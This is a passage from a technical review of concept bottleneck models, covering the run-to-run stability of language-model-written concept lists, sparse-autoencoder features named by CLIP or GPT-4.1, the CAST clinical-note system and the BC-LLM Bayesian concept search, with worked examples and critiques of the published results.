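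Riasat also compared the top-20 lists with a reference, and Gemini 3 scored 1.00 while GPT-5.2 scored 0.14. Those scores are harder to interpret because the reference ranks genes by statistical evidence alone, while the prompt asked for size as well. GPT-5.2 may have scored lower because it followed the prompt. Anyone who scores a language model's concept list against an expert's should first check that both were given the same instructions.

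### Language models and data samples

When CBM researchers try a second language model, they usually compare accuracy but not the concepts themselves. *Coreset Selection via LLM-based Concept Bottlenecks* (2025), which uses concept scores to pick a small, useful set of training images, found that concepts from LLaVA and from GPT led to comparable performance. The MoTIF researchers compared three sizes of Qwen 3 on HMDB51, a dataset of 51 human actions. With the same CLIP network, the models with 4, 8 and 30 billion parameters produced an average of 618, 662 and 511 concepts, respectively, and accuracy was between 68.5% and 68.6% for all three. Neither comparison shows how many concepts the lists had in common.

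The nearest thing to a comparison of content comes from audio classification. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) has six audio-language models propose concepts and keeps the 22 on which enough models agree. Audio Flamingo and Qwen2.5-Omni each proposed 20 of these, while Kimi Audio and Qwen3-Omni each proposed only nine. A routine upgrade within the same model family, from Qwen2.5-Omni to Qwen3-Omni, would therefore have lost at least 11 of the 22 agreed concepts.

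These figures leave out every concept that too few models proposed, so the full lists could be either more or less similar than the agreed concepts suggest. The researchers argue that agreement across model families points to real features of the sound rather than the quirks of one model. That is reasonable, but models trained on similar text and recordings can make the same mistake. A filter based on agreement would keep that mistake and might delete a correct concept that only one model proposed.

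Whenever the language model sees examples, the vocabulary depends on them. Skirzyński and colleagues' robot vocabulary lacked four foot shapes because the sample did not show them. In MoTIF's main experiments, Qwen 3 30B wrote concepts from training videos, and the lists for the Breakfast dataset had between 186 and 366 concepts. The researchers attributed this range mainly to the size of the training sample and the text encoder used to remove near-duplicates. When they changed only the CLIP network, which supplies that encoder, the average list fell from 258 concepts to 193. An auditor would therefore need to know about changes to the filters as well as to the language model.

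*Interpreting the linear structure of vision-language model embedding spaces* (2025) reports that, among concepts a program finds inside a network, the heavily used ones stay much the same across seeds and mixtures of training data. Jaccard similarity counts every concept equally, however much the classifier uses it. If the unmatched third of a CIFAR-100 list had almost no weight in the classifier, an auditor could worry less about it, so it would help to report the similarity of the most heavily weighted concepts separately.

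### Variation in the grades

Researchers often have a language model grade a generated list, and the grades vary too. Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?*, measured variation in the lists and in the grades separately. They had five language models sort software records, such as bug reports, into categories, and compared the results with categories made by human researchers. Repeating the work on all eight datasets would have cost about $2,300, so they repeated it only on the cheapest, a set of 81 GitHub records.

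In the test of generation, each model produced the categories five times with each of two methods. A fixed formula compared every result with the human categories, so the grading could not add variation. The share of human categories covered differed by 0.03 to 0.16 between the best and worst runs. In the test of grading, three models each graded the same categories five times for quality, on a scale from 1 to 5. The gap between the highest and lowest grade averaged 0.26 points for GPT-5.2, 0.27 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.50 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

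If a developer regenerates a concept list and DeepSeek's grade falls from 4.2 to 3.8, the new list may be no worse, because DeepSeek's grades often vary that much for the same list. To find out, the developer would have to grade both lists several times and compare the averages. The same caution applies to the interpretability score that Jiang and colleagues obtained from GPT-4-turbo. The CIFAR-100 comparison avoids this problem because its text model produces the same vector for a phrase every time.

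A concept list can change between runs even when its score against a human reference stays the same. If there are ten human categories, one run might recover the first eight and another the last eight. Both cover 80%, but they share only six categories, a Jaccard similarity of 0.6. A developer therefore has to compare the lists with each other to find out whether they are stable.

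## Concepts found inside a network and named by a language model

The lists described so far came from a language model's knowledge of the classes, regardless of what the image network could detect. As a result, "loud, rasping voice" became a concept for photographs of birds. Some researchers now start with a trained network instead. They look for recurring features inside it, name them, and then build the classifier on the named features.

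### Sparse autoencoders

An image network turns each picture into a few hundred or a few thousand numbers. A single number rarely has a readable meaning, probably because networks store more features than they have numbers and spread each feature over many of them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that tries to undo this mixing. It converts the network's numbers, a, into a list of feature strengths, h, most of which are zero, and then rebuilds a from that list. Leaving out constant terms,

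h = ReLU(W_E a) and â = W_D h.

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each feature has its own direction, a column of W_D, and the reconstruction â adds up these directions in proportion to the features' strengths. Training needs images but no labels, and minimises

L = ‖a − â‖² + λ Σ h_j.

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises the use of many features at once.

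Suppose a network represents each image with two numbers, and the SAE has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). For an image with a = (1.2, 1.6), the strengths (1.2, 1.6, 0) and (0, 0, 2) both rebuild a perfectly. The first set adds up to 2.8 and the second to 2. With λ = 0.1, the losses are 0.28 and 0.2, so training favours the second set. The loss does not depend on whether a direction matches something a person would recognise.

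### Discover-then-Name

Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) built a CBM on such features in *Discover-then-Name*. They trained an SAE on CLIP's vectors for images from CC3M, a large collection of captioned web pictures. Because CLIP puts images and text in the same space, they compared each feature's direction with CLIP's vectors for the 20,000 most frequent English words and used the closest word as the name, without having a language model write anything. A linear label predictor then uses the feature strengths as concept scores. The same features and names are used for ImageNet, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Places365, a dataset of scenes.

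An auditor would have one vocabulary to review for many tasks, but with CLIP's ResNet-50 network that vocabulary has 8,192 entries. Each feature gets the closest word in a list as its name, even if no word in the list fits. Because the list contains only single common words, it has no entry for a phrase such as "irregular border".

Rao and colleagues showed people the images that most strongly activated a feature and asked whether the images had something in common and, if so, whether the feature's name described it. The features seemed more consistent than CLIP's own units. Consistency fell as the similarity between a feature's direction and its name fell, so low similarity is a useful sign that a feature may be inconsistent. The examples in the paper, such as "turquoise", "sunglasses" and "asleep", have high similarity.

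A later replication, *Revisiting Discover-Then-Name Concept Bottleneck Models* (Byrman, Kasteleyn and colleagues, 2025), confirmed the core ideas, but to a lesser extent than the original paper reported. Many active features did not match their names. The replication did not use identical data, because only about 68% of the CC3M links still worked in February 2025 and Byrman and colleagues downloaded only a tenth of Places365 to save computation. Missing images might change which features an SAE finds, but they seem less likely to explain why the names fit so poorly.

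Their remedy is a further round of training that pulls each feature's direction towards the CLIP vector for its name. At their preferred setting, the average similarity reached about 0.54. Participants in a user study found the adjusted concepts significantly easier to interpret, though accuracy fell slightly. A much stronger pull brings the similarity close to 1, but the directions are then just CLIP's word vectors, and the method again relies on a list chosen in advance.

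CLIP-like models themselves may cause part of the difficulty. *Interpreting the linear structure of vision-language model embedding spaces* reports that, in four such models, nearly every SAE feature responds almost only to images or almost only to text. The word closest to an image feature may therefore still be quite far from it.

### Mechanistic CBM

*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) presents M-CBM, a four-step system that starts from a network already trained for the task. The network need not be CLIP.

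1. They train an SAE on the network's output and delete features that are rarely active, as long as this hardly affects the network's predictions.
2. GPT-4.1 sees ten images that activate a feature strongly, with the relevant regions highlighted, and ten that do not activate it. Half of the second group are close lookalikes of the first. GPT-4.1 writes a short name, which must not be a class name, and the program merges names that are nearly identical.
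3. GPT-4.1 then labels up to about 1,000 images per concept as showing it or not, in grids of 25, with the feature's 25 most activating images as a reference.
4. A new concept layer learns from those labels, and a sparse linear label predictor goes on top.

This produced 278 concepts for the bird dataset CUB, 73 for the skin-lesion dataset ISIC2018 and 2,648 for ImageNet. Naming and labelling cost about 16 cents per concept, or roughly $45 for CUB.

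The third step is needed because a name is "only a hypothesis" about what a feature detects. M-CBM therefore doesn't use the SAE's feature strengths as concept scores. If GPT-4.1 misnames a feature but labels the images correctly for that name, the new score can still be valid, but the original network may not have used that concept.

De Santis and colleagues compare models at the same number of contributing concepts (NCC) to limit leakage. A concept's contribution to a class is the absolute value of its score times its weight, and NCC is the average number of concepts needed to reach 95% of the total. If five concepts contribute 4, 2, 1, 0.2 and 0.1, the first three are enough, whereas the older measure, NEC, would count all five. The table gives accuracy at an NCC of five, averaged over the seven classes for ISIC2018 so that common moles do not dominate.

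| Model | CUB | ISIC2018 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network without a bottleneck | 76.7% | 75.4% | 76.2% |
| Label-free CBM | 58.1% | 64.3% | 62.2% |
| Discover-then-Name, CLIP ViT-B/16 | 48.1% | 42.5% | 60.2% |
| VLG-CBM, every concept checked on every image | 69.1% | 64.6% | too costly |
| M-CBM | 73.7% | 70.1% | 72.2% |

Discover-then-Name is at a disadvantage because its CLIP network was not trained on these classification tasks. The other three CBMs use the network in the first row, which was trained on them.

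De Santis and colleagues changed VLG-CBM for this comparison. The original version searches each image only for the concepts listed for that image's class. When they replaced the concepts with random phrases such as "bird pizza", the original version still came close to the accuracy of the network without a bottleneck, with only one or two concepts per prediction. If a phrase can be positive only for one species, learning the phrase is nearly the same as learning the species. This leak may account for part of the 60.4% that VLG-CBM scored on CUB in the earlier comparison at five effective concepts.

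M-CBM also leaks information. At an NCC of ten or more, it was about as accurate with random phrases as with its real concepts. The real concepts improved accuracy only when explanations were short.

It is also unclear how much of M-CBM's lead comes from finding concepts inside the network and how much comes from its labelling model. M-CBM used GPT-4.1 to label images, while VLG-CBM used Grounding DINO, and nobody tested GPT-4.1 with a concept list written in the usual way. Replacing GPT-4.1 with the open model InternVL3.5, on the same SAE features, cut M-CBM's ImageNet accuracy from 72.2% to 56.8%, below Label-free CBM.

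GPT-4.1 matched CUB's human labels for 293 attributes 65.9% of the time with only the concept's name, 69.5% with the reference images and 74.0% when it saw one image at a time. Mistakes in the crowdworkers' labels lower all three figures. The single-image method needs 25 times as many calls, so the published models use image grids, which are less accurate.

M-CBM's explanations are easier to understand than those of Discover-then-Name. For one melanoma, the two contributing concepts in Discover-then-Name were "magnesium" and "ted". M-CBM's largest contribution, 5.0, came from "atypical irregular dark brown to black blotches with asymmetric borders and variegated pigmentation", and the next largest was 1.0. A dermatologist would understand the phrase, but it combines the irregular border, the asymmetry and the mixed colours of the invented skin model into a single score. A clinician who agrees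 about the colours but disagrees about the border cannot correct the border separately. The phrase is also close to a description of melanoma itself.

### A real feature with the wrong name

A language model might give the name "blue-white veil", a recognised sign of melanoma, to an SAE feature that actually responds to flash glare on skin. The network may rely heavily on the feature, and the name would look convincing in a list of concepts. Researchers therefore need separate tests for whether the feature is real and whether the name fits it.

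One test of the features feeds the SAE's reconstruction back into the network in place of the original numbers. De Santis and colleagues compute

recovered loss = 1 − (L_SAE − L_original) / (L_zero − L_original),

where each L is the network's prediction error, and L_zero is the error when all the numbers are zero. Errors of 1.4, 1 and 5 would give 0.9. Their bird features recovered 89% of the loss and 98% of the accuracy. This shows that the set as a whole carries most of what the network uses, but says little about any one feature. For that, researchers can remove a feature and see whether predictions change, or retrain the SAE and see whether the feature returns. Neither test involves the name.

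Rao and colleagues tested names by asking people. Klotz (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, instead matched features to human-labelled concepts, and got better matches by letting several features together represent one concept. Klotz then changed an attribute in the image and checked whether the matched features responded selectively and in the expected direction. If "red head" is the right name, recolouring the head, but not the background, should lower the feature's strength. For CLIP and DINOv2, sparse autoencoders with more features sometimes did worse on this test.

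A set of real, well-named features can still be incomplete. Kulkarni (2026), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, found that most SAE features in vision models were hard to interpret or had little controllable effect on the output, and that an SAE may never find a concept the user wants. Kulkarni's system prunes the weak features and adds user-specified concepts. A dermatologist who needs "streaks" would have to add that concept if the network had not learned to detect them.

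### The same network, five seeds

Like lists written by a language model, features found inside a network can vary between runs, even when the network itself stays fixed. *Interpreting the linear structure of vision-language model embedding spaces* tested this by training five sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with 4,096 features each on the same outputs from SigLIP2, Google's vision-language model, changing only the random seed. Under the best one-to-one pairing of two SAEs' features, the paired directions had an average similarity of 0.16.

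They then ranked each SAE's features by average strength across the dataset. The top 512 accounted for about 99% of total strength, and comparing only those gave a similarity of 0.92. If the full comparison used the same pairs, the other 3,584 features would have an average similarity of about 0.05. These figures measure the similarity of directions, so they aren't comparable with the semantic Jaccard similarity of 0.48 for GPT-3.5's lists.

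An auditor who reviews the 512 strongest features can expect to find close counterparts after retraining. Approval of the other features applies only to the SAE that was audited, so the developer has to save it. Reviewing the common features first is sensible, but average strength is a poor guide to medical importance. A feature with strength 5 on one image in 10,000 has an average of 0.0005, while one with strength 1 on a tenth of images has an average of 0.1. The first could be a rare skin sign that decides the diagnosis for the few patients who have it. M-CBM's pruning step might remove such a feature, because losing it would barely change the average error.

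The same feature can also get a different name. When InternVL3.5 replaced GPT-4.1 in M-CBM, the same bird features yielded 195 concepts instead of 278, and the skin features 38 instead of 73. De Santis and colleagues attribute the drop to vaguer names, which the program merged more often. But they had also changed the text model that compares names while keeping the cut-off at 0.98, which could have caused some of the merging. The small margins of error on M-CBM's accuracy, such as 0.13 points on CUB, do not reflect this variation, because all three runs used the same annotations.

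### CAST: removing templates from hospital notes

*Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (Mu and Chen, 2026) uses SAEs on text. Its system, CAST, reads an intensive-care patient's discharge note and predicts whether the patient will die within 30 days of leaving hospital. In the 49,832 notes from MIMIC-IV, about 3.7% of patients died within that time. A model for this task can learn from a hospital's templates and boilerplate instead of the patient's condition. Clinicians also found this false signal in HACHI, a project where they revise a model's concepts.

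The sparse autoencoder has 8,192 features and works inside either ClinicalBERT or Clinical-Longformer, two medical text networks. For each active feature, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, used the ten passages that activated the feature most to write a description, assign a category and label the feature as related to mortality or not. Gemini also wrote medical search terms, which a program looked up in ICD-10, the standard catalogue of diagnosis codes. Gemini could choose codes only from the results.

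Mu and Chen ran this three times. They marked a feature for removal only if every run called it an artifact of formatting or anonymisation, with no relation to mortality. About half of the features that any run had flagged as artifacts met this standard. During training, CAST subtracts the marked features from the network's internal state h:

h′ = h − Σ z_j d_j,

where z_j is a marked feature's strength and d_j its direction. Everything else passes through, including whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. CAST is therefore not a strict CBM, and its named features do not fully determine a prediction.

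The table compares CAST with ordinary training and with deleting the visible artifacts from the text beforehand. All rows use the networks' 11th layer, and CAST uses a TopK SAE. In the first F1 column, a predicted risk above 0.5 counts as a predicted death. The second column uses the cut-off that worked best on separate validation notes.

| Network | Method | F1 at 0.5 | F1, tuned cut-off | AUC |
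|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalBERT | Ordinary training | 0.260 | 0.294 | 0.832 |
| ClinicalBERT | Artifacts deleted from the text | 0.247 | 0.300 | 0.855 |
| ClinicalBERT | CAST | 0.296 | 0.300 | 0.858 |
| Clinical-Longformer | Ordinary training | 0.176 | 0.329 | 0.867 |
| Clinical-Longformer | Artifacts deleted from the text | 0.225 | 0.324 | 0.857 |
| Clinical-Longformer | CAST | 0.279 | 0.341 | 0.874 |

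Most of the F1 gain disappears once each model has a suitable cut-off. Across eight comparisons with ordinary training, CAST never significantly improved F1 at a tuned cut-off. It significantly improved AUC in four and made the predicted risks more accurate as probabilities in seven. For ClinicalBERT, deleting the artifacts from the text worked almost as well as CAST, though it leaves no record of which features the model used.

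There is better evidence that the features themselves are real. Removing artifact features improved ClinicalBERT's performance, while removing the same number of mortality-related features reduced it. CAST also estimates how much each feature moved a given prediction. On 30 notes, the ranking from these estimates had a correlation of 0.976 with the ranking from removing the features. Experts could use the estimated ranking to start with the few hundred features that matter most.

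Mu and Chen designed CAST to keep models robust when they move to a new setting, but have not tested it in one. They ran the trained models on 42,548 notes from an older database, MIMIC-III, but say this is not a test of distribution shift. Both databases come from the same Boston hospital and overlap in time, so some patients may be in both, and the SAEs had trained on notes from both. On the MIMIC-III notes, the best CAST version had a higher F1 than ordinary training for each network and layer. For Clinical-Longformer's eighth layer, F1 rose from 0.222 with ordinary training to 0.331 with CAST, while AUC fell from 0.850 to 0.843.

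No clinician has checked the names, the codes or the list of removed features, and some of the printed examples need checking. One feature that raises the predicted risk appears in the main results as "COPD exacerbation", a flare-up of chronic lung disease. Its longer description refers only to worsening symptoms, and the sample passage mentions fever, worsening pain and drainage, which sounds more like advice about a wound. Its other code is for a flare-up of myasthenia gravis, a muscle disease. The search probably matched the word "exacerbation", and choosing from retrieved candidates ensures only that a code exists, so it may not fit the feature.

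Another feature responds to a soft abdomen with normal bowel sounds, but its code, R19.1, means abnormal bowel sounds. Gemini's prompt may contribute to such mismatches because it requires five medical search terms even for features that detect formatting. Gemini labeled between 71% and 80% of all features as related to mortality, so selecting features by that label would still leave an expert most of them to read.

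A clinician might object to some of the removals as well. One of the features labeled as formatting in all three runs responds to phrases that refer to details elsewhere in the note. Its sample passage describes a review of the patient's body systems as "unchanged from admission", which is information about the patient.

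## BC-LLM: keeping a probability for each proposed concept

When a language model writes only one concept list, every concept on it looks equally certain, including those that a second run would have left out. *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2024) describes BC-LLM, a method that keeps many short lists and counts how often each concept appears in them. For example, a concept in 18 of 20 lists gets a probability of 0.9.

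Each list has four to ten concepts, all written as yes/no questions such as "Does the note mention the patient having substance dependence?" Each list also has its own label predictor, a logistic regression like the one in the invented skin-lesion model. BC-LLM averages the predictions from these regressions.

BC-LLM takes a Bayesian approach, starting with a prior (how plausible each concept is before seeing the data) and revising it into a posterior (how plausible the concept is afterwards). There are standard ways to do this for a fixed set of candidate concepts, but the questions one could ask about a hospital note are endless. A question about smoking, for example, could concern current smoking, past smoking, an attempt to quit or substance use in general. Annotating thousands of notes for every variant would cost too much, so BC-LLM has the language model suggest a few concepts at a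 time and annotates only those.

### Replacing one concept at a time

The language model first writes key phrases for each training example, such as "diabetes". A regression finds the phrases that best predict the outcome, and the language model turns them into a starting list of concepts. BC-LLM then goes through the list one position at a time:

1. It drops the concept in that position and splits the training data at random into two halves.
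2. On the first half, it fits a regression that predicts the outcome from the remaining concepts and the key phrases. Phrases with large weights point to information that the remaining concepts miss.
3. The language model sees those phrases and proposes about ten replacement concepts, with a probability for each.
4. The language model answers all the proposed questions for every example, with 1 for yes, 0 for no, or a probability if it is unsure.
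5. BC-LLM compares a candidate with the dropped concept on the second half of the data, and keeps one of them.

The prompt for the third step rules out questions that merely join two concepts, questions that nearly always get a "yes", and questions whose answers would match those for an existing concept more than 95% of the time.

Annotation uses the most queries. With 1,000 notes, four concepts and five passes through the list, the fourth step takes 20,000 queries. It would take ten times as many if the language model answered each candidate question separately.

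Feng and colleagues considered two simpler ways to propose concepts. In one, the language model relies on its prior alone, without seeing any data. The accept-or-reject step would still be valid, but most proposals would be irrelevant to the outcome, and BC-LLM would have to annotate every example for each proposal before rejecting it. If one proposal in 100 were useful, finding it would take about ten batches, or 10,000 queries for 1,000 notes.

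The other option is to show the language model evidence from all the data and treat its proposal as a draw from the posterior. Under that assumption, the method would accept every proposal without testing it. But language models are not reliable at this kind of inference, and a concept that matched the training outcomes by chance would be added to the list. Using half the data for proposals makes them relevant and leaves the other half to test them.

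### One acceptance step

Let L_new be the probability that the list with the candidate gives to the outcomes in the second half, after learning from the first half. Let L_old be the same probability for the list with the dropped concept, the incumbent. In the version with a single candidate, BC-LLM accepts it with probability

α = min(1, L_new / L_old).

These probabilities are tiny, so programs work with their logarithms. Suppose the log-likelihood is −210 with the candidate and −212 with the incumbent. The ratio is e² = 7.4, so BC-LLM accepts the candidate. If the values are reversed, the ratio is e⁻² = 0.14, and BC-LLM accepts the worse candidate 14% of the time.

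BC-LLM gets its probabilities by sometimes accepting a worse concept. If the language model proposed the two concepts equally often and the gap stayed at 2, the better one would hold the position 88% of the time and the other 12%. A program that always kept the better concept would end with a single list. HACHI, a later system that Feng, Kothari and colleagues developed in *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models* (2026), keeps only the better-performing concept and has clinicians review the list.

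With ten candidates, BC-LLM first draws one at random, favouring those that do well on the second half, and then uses a longer formula that accounts for all ten. The formulas give exact posterior probabilities only if the language model proposes concepts in proportion to their true posterior given the first half. No real model does, so the resulting shares are approximate.

BC-LLM draws a new split at every step, so the second half, which is used to test a proposed concept, may include patients who were already used to select the current one. This gives the current concept a small advantage. A final evaluation still needs patients whom the procedure has never used.

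### The convergence theorem and its conditions

Feng and colleagues prove that BC-LLM finds the best list of K concepts even if the language model's prior is wrong or inconsistent. As the number of training examples grows without limit, the long-run share of time that the procedure spends on the best list approaches 100%. The order of the concepts doesn't matter. The main conditions are:

- The examples are independent draws from the same population.
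- One list predicts better than all others, by some fixed margin.
- No concept in a list is close to being a weighted combination of the others.
- Whatever concepts are currently in the list, there is a position where the best replacement is a missing concept from the best list, and the language model proposes it with at least some fixed probability η.
- The number of different concepts the language model might propose doesn't grow too fast with the amount of data.

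"Best" here means most predictive according to the language model's own annotations. If GPT-4o marked every patient whose note mentions a smoking relative as a smoker, the theorem would still apply to the faulty "smoker" annotations. It therefore does not guarantee that a concept's annotations match its name.

The condition on proposals is the hardest to check because an auditor can't know how often a language model would suggest a concept it hasn't suggested. BC-LLM can recover from a bad suggestion, but if the language model never suggests streaks as a sign of melanoma, BC-LLM won't add them to the list, however much data it has. Key phrases reduce this risk because they come from the examples, though the language model also writes the phrases.

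The theorem is also less useful when concepts are near-synonyms. If two questions about smoking got the same answers for every patient, swapping one for the other would give an equally good list, and the theorem would not apply. It would apply if the answers differed slightly, but one list would be only slightly better than the other, so it might take a very large dataset to separate them.

For example, suppose the right concept improves the log-likelihood over the wrong one by an average of 0.01 per patient. With 50 patients in the second half, the expected gap is 0.5, and BC-LLM would accept a proposal of the wrong concept about 61% of the time. With 500 patients, the expected gap is 5 and the acceptance rate falls to about 0.7%. These calculations ignore chance variation in the gap, which would sometimes give the wrong concept the higher likelihood.

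The number of passes also matters, because the theorem applies to an endless run and gives little indication of how close a short run will get. Bayesian programs usually draw thousands of samples, but Feng and colleagues used about five passes, since every step requires new annotations. Their proof guarantees a chance of at least η^K of reaching the best list in one pass. With four concepts and η = 0.5, that is 6%, or 28% over five passes. The real chance is probably higher, because the bound covers only one route to the best list and the researchers begin with a pass that always picks the strongest candidate.

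BC-LLM keeps the last 20 lists as the posterior sample. Consecutive lists differ by at most one concept, and in a list of four, each position is considered for replacement only once every four steps. A newly accepted concept therefore usually stays for at least four of the 20 lists. A reported probability of 0.2 may mean that BC-LLM accepted the concept once and replaced it at the next opportunity.

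### Recovering five planted factors

To test whether BC-LLM finds the right concepts, the researchers needed data in which they knew the answer. They took hospital notes from MIMIC-IV and invented an outcome that depended on five social factors recorded in them:

log-odds = 4 × unemployed + 4 × retired + 4 × alcohol − 4 × smoking + 5 × drugs.

The alcohol and smoking factors included past use. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, proposed and annotated the concepts. Its training gave it no useful information about the outcome, because the outcome existed only in the experiment. The researchers trained on 100, 200, 400 or 800 notes, tested on 500 others, and repeated this with four random samples.

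They measured concept precision and concept recall. Precision is the share of concepts in a sampled list that match a planted factor, averaged over the lists. Recall is the share of sampled lists that contain a planted factor, averaged over the factors. If alcohol and drugs appeared in all 20 lists, smoking in 18, retirement in 12 and unemployment in 10, recall would be 0.8.

BC-LLM did better on these measures than two simpler methods, one-pass summarization and boosting. One-pass summarization asks the language model once to turn the key-phrase regression into a list of concepts. Boosting repeatedly shows the language model examples the classifier got wrong and asks for another concept. BC-LLM also predicted the outcome better than both methods, and its lead grew with more notes. With 400 notes, it predicted as well as a model given the five true factors.

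The matching rule was lenient, counting a concept as correct if its annotations had a correlation above 0.5, in either direction, with those of a planted factor. For example, if 50 of 100 patients have ever smoked and 25 of them still do, the correlation between "currently smokes" and "has ever smoked" is 0.58. "Currently smokes" would therefore count as recovering "has ever smoked", although the answers differ for a quarter of the patients. Feng and colleagues checked the matches by hand and found the concepts closely related in every case, but a closely related concept may still be too imprecise for a doctor judging a patient's risk.

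Each list also had six concepts, but there were only five factors. A list with five correct concepts and one unrelated concept would therefore have a precision of 0.83, and a list could score 1 only if the sixth concept was another version of one of the five.

The planted effects were much stronger than most real risk factors. A weight of 4 multiplies the odds by 55, so a patient whose only listed factor was unemployment had a 98% chance of the outcome. The researchers also used only two sections of each note, including the social history, where doctors record such factors. The experiment shows that the search works when the effects are strong and the notes record the factors.

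### Iterative methods without probabilities

The boosting method follows *Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck* (Ludan, Lyu and colleagues, 2023). A language model can read only a few misclassified examples at once, so it may propose a concept that fits those and few others. Boosting also can't revise a concept after adding it, whereas BC-LLM revisits every position in its list of concepts. If an early round added "smokes" where "uses drugs" would have been better, boosting would keep "smokes" even after adding "uses drugs".

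In the comparison, boosting ran for ten rounds and added at most one concept in each, while BC-LLM made 30 replacement steps (six concepts over five passes) with up to ten candidates each. Some of BC-LLM's lead may therefore come from trying more concepts rather than from its acceptance rule. Testing a version of BC-LLM that always took the best of the same candidates would have separated the two explanations.

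Cost limits all methods that query a large language model for every example. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) notes that Ludan's method needed several GPT-4 queries per text, which restricted it to 250 texts from each dataset. Bhan, Choho and colleagues (2025) avoid this expense with CT-CBM, which uses a small language model to create concept labels and adds important, identifiable concepts one by one. For tasks with few labelled examples, Zheng, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Adaptive Concept Discovery for Interpretable Few-Shot Text Classification*, predict directly from the similarity between texts and concepts.

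### Telling related birds apart

For CUB, Feng and colleagues set 37 tasks, and in each the classifier had to distinguish the species in one family of birds. They replaced the species names with arbitrary codes so that the language model could not use what it knew about each species. It had to draw its concepts from key phrases describing the photographs, so it was unlikely to suggest things a photograph can't show, such as birdsong or a mineral's hardness.

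BC-LLM with GPT-4o-mini had an average accuracy of 0.680. A CBM with human-chosen concepts reached 0.658, and a ResNet image network without a bottleneck reached 0.664. The uncertainty intervals overlap, so the results don't establish that BC-LLM is better than either. They suggest that classifiers can use short lists of readable concepts with little loss of accuracy on these tasks, which are each easier than telling apart all 200 species.

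An earlier version of the study gives separate results for seven families. The figures are AUCs.

| Family (number of species) | BC-LLM | One-pass | Boosting | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albatross (3) | 0.837 | 0.833 | 0.775 | 0.837 |
| Auklet (4) | 0.884 | 0.865 | 0.733 | 0.831 |
| Blackbird (4) | 0.869 | 0.719 | 0.749 | 0.857 |
| Bunting (3) | 0.932 | 0.629 | 0.681 | 0.919 |
| Flycatcher (7) | 0.862 | 0.800 | 0.784 | 0.817 |
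| Sparrow (21) | 0.803 | 0.723 | 0.618 | 0.812 |
| Tern (7) | 0.817 | 0.705 | 0.609 | 0.714 |

The intervals of BC-LLM and ResNet overlap for every bird group except terns. ResNet was also at a disadvantage because it had about 30 training photographs per species and the researchers retrained only its last layer. BC-LLM's advantage over one-pass summarization is clearer, especially for buntings.

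The bunting concepts suggest a reason. One-pass summarization chose "bird sitting sideways", "bird on a perch" and "bird feeding or foraging", which describe what the bird was doing when it was photographed. BC-LLM gave concepts about position and background a low probability, which fell further as the training set grew from a third of the photographs to all of them. An auditor could use this trend to identify spurious concepts, because one that looks useful in a small sample should lose probability with more data, unless the spurious correlation holds throughout the dataset, as it might for the rulers in a set of skin photographs.

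Feng and colleagues repeated the bird comparison with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. BC-LLM's accuracy was 0.665, compared with 0.640 for boosting and 0.583 for one-pass summarization, and the intervals again overlapped.

They also showed the bunting classifiers two photographs of a dog. When the dog wore a rainbow unicorn costume, one-pass summarization and boosting gave a probability above 95% to the most colourful kind of bunting. BC-LLM was less certain, presumably because its sampled lists led to different predictions. All the classifiers had to choose among three buntings, so none could indicate that the picture showed no bird.

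### Readmission after heart failure

The third test used real discharge notes and a real outcome, whether a heart-failure patient returned to hospital unexpectedly within 30 days. The data science team at Zuckerberg San Francisco General Hospital had a model that predicted this from laboratory values and other recorded measurements, with an AUC of 0.60. BC-LLM kept that model's prediction as one input and added four concepts from the notes, using a version of GPT-4o approved for private health data. After training on 1,000 patients, it reached an AUC of 0.64 on 500 others.

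That is a modest gain on a small test set. Assuming a quarter of the 500 patients were readmitted, the 95% interval around 0.64 would run from about 0.58 to 0.70. The difference between the models is more certain than this interval suggests, because both were tested on the same patients, but the gain might be smaller or absent at a second hospital.

In interviews for the earlier version, four clinicians found the new model much easier to interpret than the old one. Those on the hospital's data science team had not thought of many of its concepts. They pointed out that substance dependence, for example, is rarely recorded directly in the hospital's tables. They also valued concepts they could act on, for example by helping patients control their diabetes.

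### What the clinicians' ratings measure

Four clinicians also rated 23 features for their relevance to readmission risk, from 1 (low) to 3 (high). They saw BC-LLM's concepts and the other methods' features in random order, without being told which method had produced each one. BC-LLM's concepts averaged 2.5, and no other method's features averaged above 2.1.

The masking was only partial, because raters could tell the source of some concepts from their wording. "What are the patient's lab results for Lactate Dehydrogenase?" obviously came from the hospital's tables, unlike "Does the patient have substance dependence?" Three of the four clinicians interviewed earlier belonged to the team whose model BC-LLM was revising, and one was a co-author of the study. If the same people did the rating, some may have recognised the concepts.

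The ratings are evidence of a concept's relevance to the task, which is one part of content validity. They are weaker evidence that BC-LLM learned something from the patient data. GPT-4o was trained on text about heart failure, so a list of textbook risk factors that it wrote without any patient data might also score well. A predictive but unfamiliar concept could score badly. The AUC is better evidence that BC-LLM learned from the data, since it depends on patients' outcomes.

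The clinicians also rated slightly different questions from those in the model. They saw "Does the patient have substance dependence?", but the questions in the model were about whether the note mentions it. If nobody wrote down a patient's addiction, the answer is "no". The answer therefore depends partly on how thorough the doctor was, and a clinician can rate the condition as highly relevant without considering that.

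A relevance rating also doesn't show whether GPT-4o's annotations are correct, whether the weights have the right sign and size, or what the list leaves out. For example, the 23 features also included "Does the patient have complex medical history?" A clinician could reasonably give it a 3, yet two clinicians reading the same note could disagree about the answer.

### How variants of one concept share probability

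BC-LLM can phrase a question about smoking in many ways, so the probability of "smoking" is often spread over several concepts. Feng and colleagues give examples of rephrasings ("smoking in the present or the past" and "currently smoking or having smoked"), overlapping questions (whether the patient smokes now) and opposites (whether the note does not mention smoking). They display the sampled concepts as a tree that puts related concepts on neighbouring branches and shows each one's share of the sample.

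Take two invented sets of 20 sampled lists:

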